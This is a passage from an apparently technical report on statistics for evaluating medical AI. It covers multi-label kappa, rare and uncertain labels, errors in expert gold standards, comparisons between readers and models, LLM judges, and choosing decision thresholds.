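Pooling all 13,230 case–label pairs gives a kappa of 0.74, although no label with more than five positives has a kappa above 0.52. A reader who called every X-ray normal without looking would get a pooled kappa of 0.79, despite having a kappa of 0 on every label. The "no findings" label is positive in 82% of patients and each of the others in 8% or fewer, so always guessing the more common answer for each label produces a high pooled kappa.

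A high pooled kappa is therefore weak evidence that a model is good, unless the researchers also report the kappa they would get by assigning the same labels to every case in the data.

### Labels with few positives or none

In the table above, the tool has a perfect kappa for tuberculosis and pneumothorax, which have six positives between them. The macro kappa is 0.48 with these two labels and 0.33 without them. Only one patient has pneumothorax, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on that label runs from 0.025 to 1. A macro average gives this patient as much influence as the 1,207 patients with normal X-rays combined.

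If a label has no positives in the test set, its AUC is undefined because there are no positive–negative pairs. Kappa is 0 if the model flags any case for that label and undefined (0/0) if it doesn't. Software may stop with an error, skip the label or fill in a number. If 13 of 14 labels have an AUC of 0.90, entering 0 for the last one would lower the macro average to 0.84. Skipping the label is better, as long as the researchers name it and compare all models on the same remaining labels.

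Researchers can also set a minimum number of positives beforehand. *Beyond Multi-Stage Pipelines* (2026), on retinal diseases, groups 38 diseases that have at least six training images and separates 21 rarer ones. This is sensible, but an average over the 38 doesn't cover the diseases that doctors are least likely to have seen.

### Scoring the whole set of labels

Exact match is the share of cases for which the model gets every label right. At threshold 0.5, the model in the running example makes 140 errors on the common finding and 104 on the rare one. Exact match is therefore between 75.6%, if no patient has both errors, and 86%, if every patient with an error on the rare finding also has one on the common finding. The two-by-two tables don't show which errors occur together, so we can't calculate the exact figure from them.

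Exact match becomes very strict as labels are added. A model that is 95% accurate on each of 14 labels, with independent errors, gets every label right in only 49% of cases. Exact match also gives a case with one missed nodule the same score as a case with all 14 labels wrong.

Hamming loss is the share of case–label pairs that the model gets wrong, which is (140 + 104)/2,000, or 0.122, in this example. It equals one minus the average accuracy, so, like accuracy, it can be misleading when a finding is rare. If the model stopped flagging the rare finding, its Hamming loss would improve to 0.095. Zhang and colleagues partly guard against this by also optimising the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is zero for a model that never flags anything.

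Proportional overlap is the number of labels assigned by both the model and the gold standard, divided by the number assigned by at least one of them. If the gold standard lists edema and a fracture and the model lists only edema, the overlap is 1/2. The measure ignores labels that neither assigned, which is useful when most labels are absent from most cases. But it is undefined (0/0) when neither assigns any labels, and having no labels is often correct for a chest X-ray.

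### A kappa for label sets

None of these measures corrects for chance, and ordinary Cohen's kappa doesn't fit whole label sets because it requires each rater to put a case in exactly one category. One workaround is to treat each combination of labels as a category. A diabetic foot ulcer competition on Grand Challenge did this with two conditions, which gives four classes: none, infection, ischaemia (poor blood supply) and both. But 14 labels give 16,384 combinations, most of which hardly ever occur. Kappa would also count it as complete disagreement if one rater chose "edema" and the other chose "edema and effusion".

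Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, developed a better solution while studying how teachers grade mathematics exams by ticking comments on a list. They started from Fleiss' kappa, a 1971 measure for any number of raters who each choose one category. Their version lets raters choose several:

κ = [sum over labels of (observed agreement − chance agreement)]/[sum over labels of (1 − chance agreement)].

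For each label, observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who made the same choice about a case, either both choosing the label or both leaving it out. Chance agreement is r² + (1 − r)², where r is the share of all ratings that include the label. If every rater must choose exactly one category, the result equals Fleiss' kappa.

This formula avoids the pooling problem because it calculates chance agreement within each label before summing. With the model and the gold standard as the two raters, the running model scores 0.63. The model that ignores the image scores −0.30 at threshold 0.3. This score is negative because the formula, like Scott's pi, assumes that both raters have the same underlying rate for each label, and the model's rates are far from the real ones.

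An older method adds up Cohen's observed and chance agreement over the labels in the same way. It gives 0.64 for the running model and exactly 0 for the one that ignores the image. For the nine labels in the outpatient study it gives 0.38, about half the value from pooling all the pairs. The method works for only two raters, which is enough to compare a model with a gold standard. Moons and Vandervieren cite a simulation in which it was usually closer to the true kappa than the plain average of the labels' kappas.

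Both formulas give rare labels little weight. The result is an average of the labels' kappas, each weighted by one minus that label's chance agreement, and chance agreement is high for a rare label. In the running example, the rare finding has about a quarter of the weight. If a rare finding matters more, researchers can multiply each label's terms by a weight they choose.

Moons and Vandervieren tested their formula by reanalysing diagnoses that 30 child psychiatrists made of 27 cases. Three or four psychiatrists rated each case, and each could choose up to three of 20 diagnostic categories. Overall kappa was 0.375. It was 1.00 for intellectual disability, 0.20 for childhood anxiety disorders and below zero for eating disorders. Four categories that nobody used had no effect on the result.

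A label that every rater chooses for every case has no effect either. Moons and Vandervieren consider this a paradox, since the raters agree perfectly, and suggest setting chance agreement to 0 for such labels. In their example, this raises kappa from −0.33 to 0.73. For diagnostic models the correction seems unwise, because a label that is always positive in the test set provides no evidence that the model can recognise its absence.

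### Related findings

Labels are often related. Consolidation is a kind of lung opacity, so a model that misses an opacity usually gets both labels wrong, and a macro average counts the mistake twice. A "no finding" label has the same effect, because a false alarm on a normal X-ray is also a missed "no finding". Some developers use such relations in training, as in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019), but the evaluation still counts these mistakes twice.

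Moons and Vandervieren handle hierarchies by counting a rater's choice about a subcategory only if the rater chose the main category. For example, if two experts disagree about whether there is an opacity, the method does not compare their answers about its type. Each subcategory is weighted in proportion to how often it was available.

Evaluators can also merge related labels, which hides confusion between them. Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, compared two commercial tools. Only one had separate labels for edema and atelectasis, so they merged these with opacity and consolidation into "airspace disease" and found no significant difference between the tools. Merging the labels allowed the only fair comparison available, but it also meant that mistaking edema for consolidation would not lower a tool's score.

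The broadest way to merge labels is to use a single label for "anything abnormal". *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested a tool made for adults on 958 X-rays of children. The AUC for any relevant pathology was 0.94, although the tool found only 10 of 24 cases of atelectasis. Under this label, a child with both consolidation and atelectasis counts as detected if the tool finds either.

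### CheXpert: uncertain and missing labels

Wienholt and colleagues tested MedGemma on CheXpert, a public X-ray collection. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) assembled it from 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. A program extracted 14 labels from the radiologists' reports: 12 abnormalities, "Support Devices" and "No Finding". It marked a finding as positive, negative or uncertain ("cannot exclude pneumothorax"), or left it blank if the report didn't mention it.

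The published counts of positive, uncertain and negative labels add up to the same total for every finding, so the negatives must include the blanks. A "negative" may mean only that the radiologist had no reason to mention the finding. Uncertain labels are also frequent. For consolidation, 6.8% of the training studies are positive and 12.8% are uncertain, so counting the uncertain ones as positive would nearly triple the prevalence.

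Irvin and colleagues trained models with five treatments of the uncertain labels and compared their AUCs on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled. They chose five findings for their clinical importance and prevalence. The last column is the macro average.

| Uncertain labels in training | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
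| Ignored | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 | 0.889 |
| Counted as negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.889 |
| Counted as positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.893 |
| Replaced by a first model's predictions | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.894 |
| Treated as a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 | 0.895 |

The macro averages are almost identical, but the best way to treat uncertain labels differs by condition. Counting them as positive was best for atelectasis and worst for consolidation. Irvin and colleagues explain this by a common phrase in the reports, "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both labels uncertain. The radiologists who labelled the images often labelled such cases as atelectasis. The explanation is plausible, although with only 200 studies the difference for consolidation was not statistically significant.

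The final system used different treatments for different labels. On 500 test studies, with the majority vote of five radiologists as the gold standard, its AUC was 0.97 for pleural effusion, 0.85 for atelectasis and at least 0.90 for the other three labels tested. This comparison excluded the remaining nine labels, including fractures and pneumothorax.

Uncertain test labels are a separate problem. The radiologists could mark a finding as present, likely, unlikely or absent, and the researchers counted "likely" as positive and "unlikely" as negative. Leaving out the doubtful cases would probably have raised the AUCs, because doubtful cases tend to be the hardest. If nobody can resolve the doubtful labels, evaluators can compute each measure twice, first counting all of those labels as positive and then counting them all as negative. Irvin and colleagues did something similar when they checked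 the program's labels against the radiologists', assuming first that every uncertain label was right and then that every one was wrong.

Researchers still use the data set and face the same choice, as in *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025).

### Sixteen findings on one CT scan

Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, tested a commercial tool on 229 CT scans of the chest and abdomen. Some of the researchers work for the tool's maker. The gold standard was the consensus of two senior radiologists on 16 findings. The tool reported measurements and marked areas. Another radiologist converted these to yes or no with a separate cut-off for each finding, such as 40 mm for the width of the ascending aorta.

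Each "AUC" in the study therefore comes from a single operating point and equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, so Youden's J is 2 × AUC − 1. These are some of the results:

| Finding | Positives | AUC | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened pulmonary artery | 54 | 0.959 | 0.92 |
| Widened aorta | 32 | 0.947 | 0.89 |
| Emphysema | 98 | 0.941 | 0.88 |
| Liver masses | 97 | 0.793 | 0.59 |
| Kidney masses | 148 | 0.778 | 0.56 |
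| Urinary stones | 22 | 0.523 | 0.05 |

The overall AUC of 0.883 is a micro average. The tool missed 161 of the 1,328 positives and flagged 262 of the 2,336 negatives, and the average of the resulting sensitivity and specificity is 0.883. The macro average of the 15 AUCs that the researchers list separately is lower, at 0.858. The confidence interval for the overall AUC (0.872 to 0.894) is too narrow because it was calculated as if the 3,664 case–label pairs from 229 patients were independent.

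For urinary stones, the AUC and its confidence interval match only one result, in which the tool found one of the 22 patients with stones and raised no false alarms. That result gives an accuracy of 91% and a kappa of 0.08. For the widened aorta, the same reasoning implies that the tool found all 32 patients and raised 21 false alarms, which also gives an accuracy of 91% but a kappa of 0.70. The researchers didn't report kappa.

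This failure barely affects the overall figures. Across all 16 findings, the tool made 423 errors, a Hamming loss of 11.5%. Excluding urinary stones from the calculation would raise the Hamming loss slightly, to 11.7%, because missing nearly every case of a rare finding produces few errors. If the tool had detected all 22 patients with stones, the overall AUC would have risen only from 0.883 to 0.891.

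The tool had qualified for the study partly because its AUC was at least 0.81 for every finding in earlier tests. Nechaev and colleagues suggest that it missed the stones because many scans were made only with contrast dye, and stones show up best without it. But according to their methods section, they excluded contrast scans that lacked a matching scan without dye, so the cause is still unclear.

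## Expert labels as the gold standard

So far, this report has treated the gold standard as correct by definition, but the experts who usually set it make mistakes. These mistakes normally make a good model look worse than it is, but they make a model that has learned them look better. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, lists unreliable labels as the first flaw of such models, ahead of badly chosen thresholds and weak validation.

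### Where the labels come from

The strongest standards draw on information that the model doesn't have, such as a biopsy, a better scan or the patient's later history. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), the software analyzed X-rays of patients lying on their backs, and the researchers used CT scans as the gold standard. *Radiological staging clinical decision support model for rectal cancer* (2026) used pathology to check whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The model classified 37 of 50 cases correctly, while the majority vote of three radiologists reading the same MRI scans was correct in 27. If the researchers had used that vote as their gold standard, 23 of the 50 labels would have been wrong.

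Biopsies and follow-up have weaknesses too. Doctors seldom biopsy people who look healthy, so a test set of biopsied patients leaves out most of the easy negatives, along with any disease that nobody suspected. Follow-up can include everyone, but a tumour found two years later may not have existed at the time of the scan.

Most evaluators rely on people to read the images. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) counted 167 data sets used to evaluate AI for eye images. A single grader labelled 29 of them, two graders labelled 43, and three or more labelled 41. For the other 54, the number of graders was unclear.

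Two graders need a way to settle disagreements. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study in Liberia, two optometrists graded photographs of the retina and a senior specialist decided the cases they disagreed on. This saves the specialist's time, but if both optometrists overlook a lesion, nobody reviews it.

With three graders, a majority vote settles every yes-or-no question. If each has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and they err independently, the vote has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.999. Real graders don't err independently, because a faint lesion is hard for all of them to see. In adjudication, the graders first label the images separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reach a consensus. This takes longer than voting, and a confident grader may persuade colleagues who were right to change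 their labels.

The cheapest labels come from the text of existing reports, as in CheXpert, but they often differ from labels based on the images. For *VisualCheXbert* (2021), a radiologist reviewed these differences in the 500 CheXpert test studies. One reason for them, besides blanks being counted as negative, was that whoever writes a report knows the patient's history, while someone labelling the image alone doesn't. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compared the two sources on 1,000 chest X-rays and found an F1 score of only 0.69 between them even for the broadest question, whether anything was abnormal.

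*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) found an even larger gap. Across 12 findings, radiologists reading the images gave 794 positive labels, and 59% of these were negative according to the reports. Of the 618 positive labels from the reports, 40% were negative according to the images, so no model can agree closely with both sets of labels.

Asking experts to check the labels doesn't always settle whether they are correct. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked labels from CheXpert and a similar collection, MIMIC-CXR. They disagreed with each other on 47 images. On 40 of these, one accepted the label while the other saw no finding or couldn't make it out. The researchers blame poor image quality. Another possible explanation is that some labels came from reports whose authors knew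 more than the image showed.

### The ceiling that label errors set

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients really have the rare finding, and one expert with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 labels all 1,000.

| | Expert says positive | Expert says negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Truly negative | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

A perfect model flags exactly the 50 patients who have the finding. The expert labelled 64 patients positive, and the model flags only 45 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.70. The other five patients it flags count as false positives, and its kappa is 0.78. A model can score higher against these labels only by repeating the expert's mistakes.

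Because the finding is rare, the 19 healthy patients whom the expert labelled positive account for most of the reduction in a perfect model's apparent performance. For the common finding, a perfect model compared with the same expert's labels would have an apparent sensitivity of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.88.

The AUC has a ceiling as well. Let θ be the share of the expert's positives that are truly positive (45/64, or 0.703), and θ′ the share of the expert's negatives that are truly positive (5/936, or 0.005). *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) describes label errors in this way, and *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives an equation for the resulting loss. For the AUC, it becomes

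apparent AUC − 0.5 = (θ − θ′) × (true AUC − 0.5).

To see why, we can pick one patient at random from each of the expert's two groups. With probability θ(1 − θ′), the expert has labelled both correctly, and the model ranks them correctly with probability equal to its true AUC. With probability (1 − θ)θ′, the expert has labelled both wrongly, so a correct ranking counts as a mistake. Otherwise both patients belong to the same true class, and the model ranks the one labelled positive higher half the time. Adding the three cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives the equation.

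Here θ − θ′ is 0.698, so a perfect model has an apparent AUC of 0.85. The next table also shows the model from the running example at a threshold of 0.5.

| | Perfect model, by the truth | Perfect model, by the expert | Example model, by the truth | Example model, by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Kappa | 1 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
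| AUC | 1 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Errors of this kind shrink all AUCs towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the model with the highest true AUC still has the highest apparent AUC. This holds only if the expert's errors are unrelated to each model's scores among patients of the same true class. Often they are related, because cases that are hard for the expert tend to be hard for the model too.

### Models that repeat the expert's mistakes

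A model trained on the expert's labels may learn the expert's mistakes, such as regularly taking a harmless shadow for a nodule. A model that copies the expert exactly has a sensitivity, kappa and AUC of 1 against the expert's labels, although it misses 5 patients with the finding and flags 19 without it. The perfect model has a kappa of only 0.78 against the same labels, so the evaluation ranks the two models in the wrong order. A model that copies only half of the expert's 24 errors and is otherwise correct would also score higher than the perfect one.

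The risk is greatest when the training and test labels come from the same graders, which is common. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of models that grade diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes). In 36 of them, researchers split one data set at random into training and test parts, or used cross-validation, which repeats such a split. The review rated the gold standard as a high risk of bias in only eight studies, which may be too few. One reason for the rating was that researchers had used a public data set's labels without checking them.

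In *ORDER-DR*, Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on APTOS, a public collection of 3,662 retinal photographs. Weighted kappa was 0.90 on held-back APTOS photographs but 0.64 on 1,744 photographs from another collection, Messidor-2, which specialists had graded by adjudication. The model could have learned the APTOS graders' habits, or the drop could have come from differences in cameras and patients. The study can't separate these causes, but having new specialists regrade the held-back APTOS photographs would.

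### Correcting for label errors

If evaluators know the expert's error rates, they can correct for them. Let s be the expert's sensitivity and e the expert's false positive rate. Let p′ be the share of cases that the expert calls positive, q the share that the model flags, and a the share on which both say "positive". If the two err independently among patients of the same true class, then

true prevalence = (p′ − e)/(s − e),

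model's true sensitivity = (a − eq)/(p′ − e),

model's true false positive rate = (sq − a)/(s − p′).

In the example, p′ is 0.064, q is 0.136 and a is 0.0388. The formulas recover the true prevalence of 0.05, the sensitivity of 0.82 and the false positive rate of 0.10.

When findings are rare, a small error in the expert's assumed false positive rate can greatly change the corrected sensitivity. If evaluators assumed a rate of 1% instead of 2%, they would calculate a sensitivity of 0.69. If they assumed 3%, they would get 1.02, which is impossible. Few studies measure an expert's specificity precisely enough to tell these rates apart.

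The formula can overestimate sensitivity when the model shares the expert's mistakes. For the model that copies the expert, q and a are both 0.064, and the formula gives a sensitivity of 1.43, while the true value is 0.90. This error is easy to spot because sensitivity can't exceed 1, but a model that shares only some of the expert's mistakes could get a believable number that is too high.

Latent class models treat the truth as a hidden variable, and they don't require known error rates. They estimate the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity from the pattern of agreement between raters. Three raters who answer yes or no can produce eight patterns, whose shares add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The prevalence and two rates for each rater make seven unknowns. The data are therefore just sufficient if the raters do better than chance, but they leave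 nothing over for testing the model's assumptions.

The main assumption is again that raters' errors are independent given a patient's true condition. Suppose 10 of the 50 patients have a lesion too faint for anyone to see on an X-ray. All the raters call these patients healthy, so the latent class model classifies them as healthy too. It estimates a prevalence of 4% and overstates every rater's sensitivity. A fourth rater lets us test for some kinds of shared error, but adding raters can't reveal lesions that all of them miss.

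### How the choice of standard changes the results

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared majority voting with adjudication for grading diabetic retinopathy. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every disagreement until all three agreed. Together they found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. Before the discussion, the individual specialists had recognised between 74% and 82% of these, and the majority vote of their initial grades identified 88%.

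Voting helped less for milder disease. The specialists eventually found some retinopathy in 335 photographs, but their majority vote had called 80 of these healthy, a sensitivity of 76%. Individual graders had sensitivities of 70% to 80%. If three graders with a sensitivity of 75% erred independently, their majority vote would have a sensitivity of 84%, so these graders seem to have overlooked many of the same lesions. When Krause and colleagues compared the consensus with a separate vote by three ophthalmologists, the most common cause of disagreement was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

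They also measured three versions of their model against both standards. These are the AUCs for moderate or worse disease:

| Version | Majority vote | Adjudicated consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Higher image resolution | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The final version has the same AUC by both standards, but the measured benefit of higher resolution depends on the standard. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised the AUC by less than 0.01 when measured against the vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus. Sharper images probably helped the model detect tiny lesions that the voting specialists had missed, and these detections would have counted as false alarms under the vote.

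Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, used one experienced ophthalmologist's grading as the gold standard for a program tested on 1,051 patients in Italy. The program reports only "suspected" or "not suspected", so it has no ROC curve. For any retinopathy, sensitivity was 59.5%, specificity 81.4% and kappa 0.35. For moderate or worse disease, the program flagged all 25 patients but also 246 others, so kappa was 0.13.

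Without a second grader, nobody can tell how many of these results reflect the ophthalmologist's mistakes. In the data from Krause and colleagues, 5% of the photographs judged healthy by majority vote turned out to show retinopathy. At that rate, about 45 of the 866 patients whom the Italian ophthalmologist called healthy would also have it. Some of the program's 161 false alarms among those 866 patients could then be correct.

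Reviewing expert labels only where the model disagrees with them favours the model. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system*, Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026) tested software that recommends whether to inject a drug into eyes with macular degeneration. On 429 retinal scans, it agreed with the treating specialists' decisions 83.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63 and an AUC of 0.92. Three senior specialists, who did not know either answer, then regraded all the disagreements but only 25 of the 357 agreements. Against the revised standard, accuracy was 85.5%, and the kappa calculated from the published counts was 0.69.

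Regrading disagreements can raise the software's accuracy but not lower it, while regrading agreements can lower it but not raise it. The seniors changed one of the 25 agreements they reviewed. If they had changed the same share of the 332 they didn't review, about 13 more decisions would have gone against the software, and its accuracy would have been about 82.5%. One change is far too few for a reliable estimate, but it shows that the improvement could be entirely due to the choice of cases to review.

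Rothaus and colleagues also reported an accuracy of 92.9% after excluding 19 scans for which the image was poor or the seniors had needed information that the software lacked. The counts show that the software had got all 19 wrong. The seniors had looked for these problems mainly among the disagreements, so the exclusion was almost bound to raise accuracy. It is still reasonable to ask how software performs when it has the same information as the experts.

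### A reader is a point, a model is a curve

Evaluators often compare a model with doctors, called readers, using a biopsy or a separate expert panel as the gold standard. A reader who answers yes or no produces a single point on the ROC plot, as does a language model that gives only such answers. A fair comparison again sets the reader's point against the whole curve of the model being evaluated.

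Averaging the readers' results before comparing them with the model is misleading. Suppose a cautious reader has a false positive rate of 0.02 and a sensitivity of 0.60, while a lenient reader has 0.20 and 0.90. Both lie on the model's ROC curve from the running example, so each is as good as the model. Their average false positive rate is 0.11 and their average sensitivity is 0.75, but at a false positive rate of 0.11 the model's sensitivity is 0.83. The model therefore appears clearly better than the average reader, although it is no better than either of them, because the curve bends and the midpoint between two points on it lies below it.

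Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of papers comparing AI with people used the readers' average sensitivity and specificity, or measures derived from them. They recommend fitting a summary ROC curve through the readers' points instead, a method from meta-analysis. In a study of skin cancer with 22 dermatologists, the average point lay below the model's curve. But only 4 of the 22 performed worse than this average, and the area under the dermatologists' summary curve was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the model.

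They also reanalysed a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays, in which the developers had reported that their model was significantly better than four radiologists. The model's AUC was 0.77, and the radiologists' summary AUC was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.83. The interval is wide partly because there were only four radiologists, which the original test had not accounted for.

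The summary curve also has problems. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had to read most of the points off published figures by eye. Readers also tend to cluster in one part of the plot, so the rest of the curve, which the area includes, depends on the shape that the method assumes. The dermatologists' 0.97 is therefore weak evidence that they were better than the model, though it does undermine the claim that they were worse. A simpler method is to compare each reader with the model at that reader's own false positive rate and then average the differences. For the two readers above, both differences are zero.

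Comparing points without a curve can also mislead. In the retinopathy study, the three ophthalmologists had sensitivities of 75% to 76% and specificities of 97.5% to 99.1% for moderate or worse disease. The model had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 92.3% at the lenient threshold that Krause and colleagues chose for screening. The ophthalmologists' points lay close to the model's curve on the ROC plot, so the difference in sensitivity largely reflects the choice of threshold.

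### Readers who help set the standard

A reader should not be compared with a gold standard that includes the reader's own vote. If three readers toss a coin for every case, any two of them agree half the time, so kappa between them is 0. If their majority vote is then used as the gold standard, each reader agrees with it unless the other two both gave the opposite answer, which happens a quarter of the time. Agreement is 75% and kappa is 0.50, even though the readers' labels are random. A model that also tossed a coin would have a kappa of 0 and appear much worse than the readers.

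Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2022), in *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, had three Polish specialists grade 670 eyes. The final grade was the majority's, or was settled by discussion if all three differed. The specialists' kappas against this grade, which each had helped set, were 0.52, 0.78 and 0.61. But each specialist's average kappa with the other two was only between 0.31 and 0.40. Teoh, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography*, also used three specialists both as readers and as the source of the standard. The AI's grades didn't count toward that standard, so comparing its agreement with the specialists' unfairly favoured the specialists.

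*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (2025) treated the consensus of all observers, including the AI under test, as the truth. A published commentary called this circular.

One solution is to have a separate panel of experts who only set the standard. If there aren't enough experts for this, evaluators can leave out one reader at a time and compare both that reader and the model with the remaining readers.

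### Comparing a model's kappa with the experts' kappa

The kappa between experts is a fair benchmark for a model only if evaluators calculate the model's kappa in the same way. They often compare the model with a consensus and the experts with each other. A consensus contains fewer errors than a single expert's labels, so the model gets a higher kappa for that reason alone.

The next table uses the rare finding and experts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, who err independently.

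| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.61 |
| A model as good as one expert, with one expert | 0.61 |
| The same model, with the majority vote of three experts | 0.76 |
| A perfect model, with one expert | 0.78 |
| A perfect model, with the majority vote of three experts | 0.97 |

The model makes exactly as many mistakes as the experts do, but a researcher who compared 0.76 with 0.61 would conclude that it outperforms them. The fair comparison is between the average kappa of the model with each expert and the average kappa between pairs of experts, on the same cases.

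Even in a fair comparison, a model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other either because it makes fewer mistakes or because it has learned the mistakes they share. Telling these explanations apart requires a standard independent of the experts, such as biopsy results.

### Language models as graders

Researchers increasingly use language models, called "LLM judges", to grade or classify text, for example to decide whether a medical summary is accurate. They check the judge's labels against human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared the kappas for agreement between the judge and human experts in ten of them. These kappas ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78.

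The choice of human standard matters here as much as it does for images. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is a very lenient standard, because when experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, any answer matches one of them. Another judge had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered, so good agreement on one sample may not carry over to harder material.

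*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) makes the kind of fair comparison described above. Six people and a language model judged whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The model agreed with individual people on 86.7% of 180 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of 90 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.76. The model seems to agree with people nearly as well as they agree with each other, though the test used only 90 items.

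*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports both kinds of comparison. Language-model judges graded 135 submissions on three questions, and their kappas with the combined labels of five experts were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84. The researchers compare these with the kappas between pairs of experts, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.91. That comparison favours the judges, but the researchers also report the judges' kappas with individual experts, which had a similar range of 0.66 to 0.88.

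The result was less favourable in *NormasTCU* (2026), where people and language models rated how relevant Brazilian documents were to a search:

| Pairs | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Two language-model graders | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| A person and a language-model grader | 0.32 to 0.53 |

Every human-model pair agreed less than any pair of people did. The models agreed well with each other, though some of those pairs were the same model with different prompts. Agreement between language models is therefore poor evidence that they are right, and using their majority vote as the gold standard would give a higher score to another model with similar biases.

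A grader can also agree with experts at a high rate without being able to tell correct items from incorrect ones. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked annotations, nearly all of which were correct. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067. A language-model system agreed with them 95.7% of the time, and the researchers concluded that its quality was comparable to theirs. But the experts' figures imply that each expert marked only about 4% of the annotations as wrong, so a program that marked every annotation as correct would also agree with them about 96% of the time.

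*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. It leaves out one human at a time and checks whether the language model agrees with the remaining humans about as well as the one left out. This requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for several raters. By default, it allows disagreement (1 minus alpha) to grow by a tenth, so an alpha of 0.60 among the humans may fall to 0.56 when the model's labels are included. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and the model passes only if agreement stays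 above the limit in at least 95% of them.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 with the best prompt for each model. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a data set about loneliness, where alpha between the humans was 0.90.

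For one set of images, Omar and colleagues also had the correct answers. Human accuracy averaged 94%. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is less useful when people hardly agree, because a model that answers at random can pass if alpha between the humans is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when alpha is at least 0.2. They acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect a bias that the humans and the model share.

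## Choosing a threshold for use

Before a hospital can use a diagnostic model, someone has to decide how high a score must be for doctors to act on it, for example by ordering a scan or an operation. Agreement with the experts' labels can't settle this, because the labels record who has the finding but not how much harm a missed case or a false alarm does.

### Weighing the two errors

Suppose a patient has a probability r of having the disease. Let B be the benefit of acting if the patient has it, and H the harm of acting if not. Acting is worthwhile on average if rB is greater than (1 − r)H, which means

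r > H/(H + B).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/10. Someone who uses this threshold accepts up to nine false positives per true positive, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model mentioned earlier. It measures harm as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill. The estimates are 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer that doctors detect and treat, and 5% for an unnecessary intervention. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

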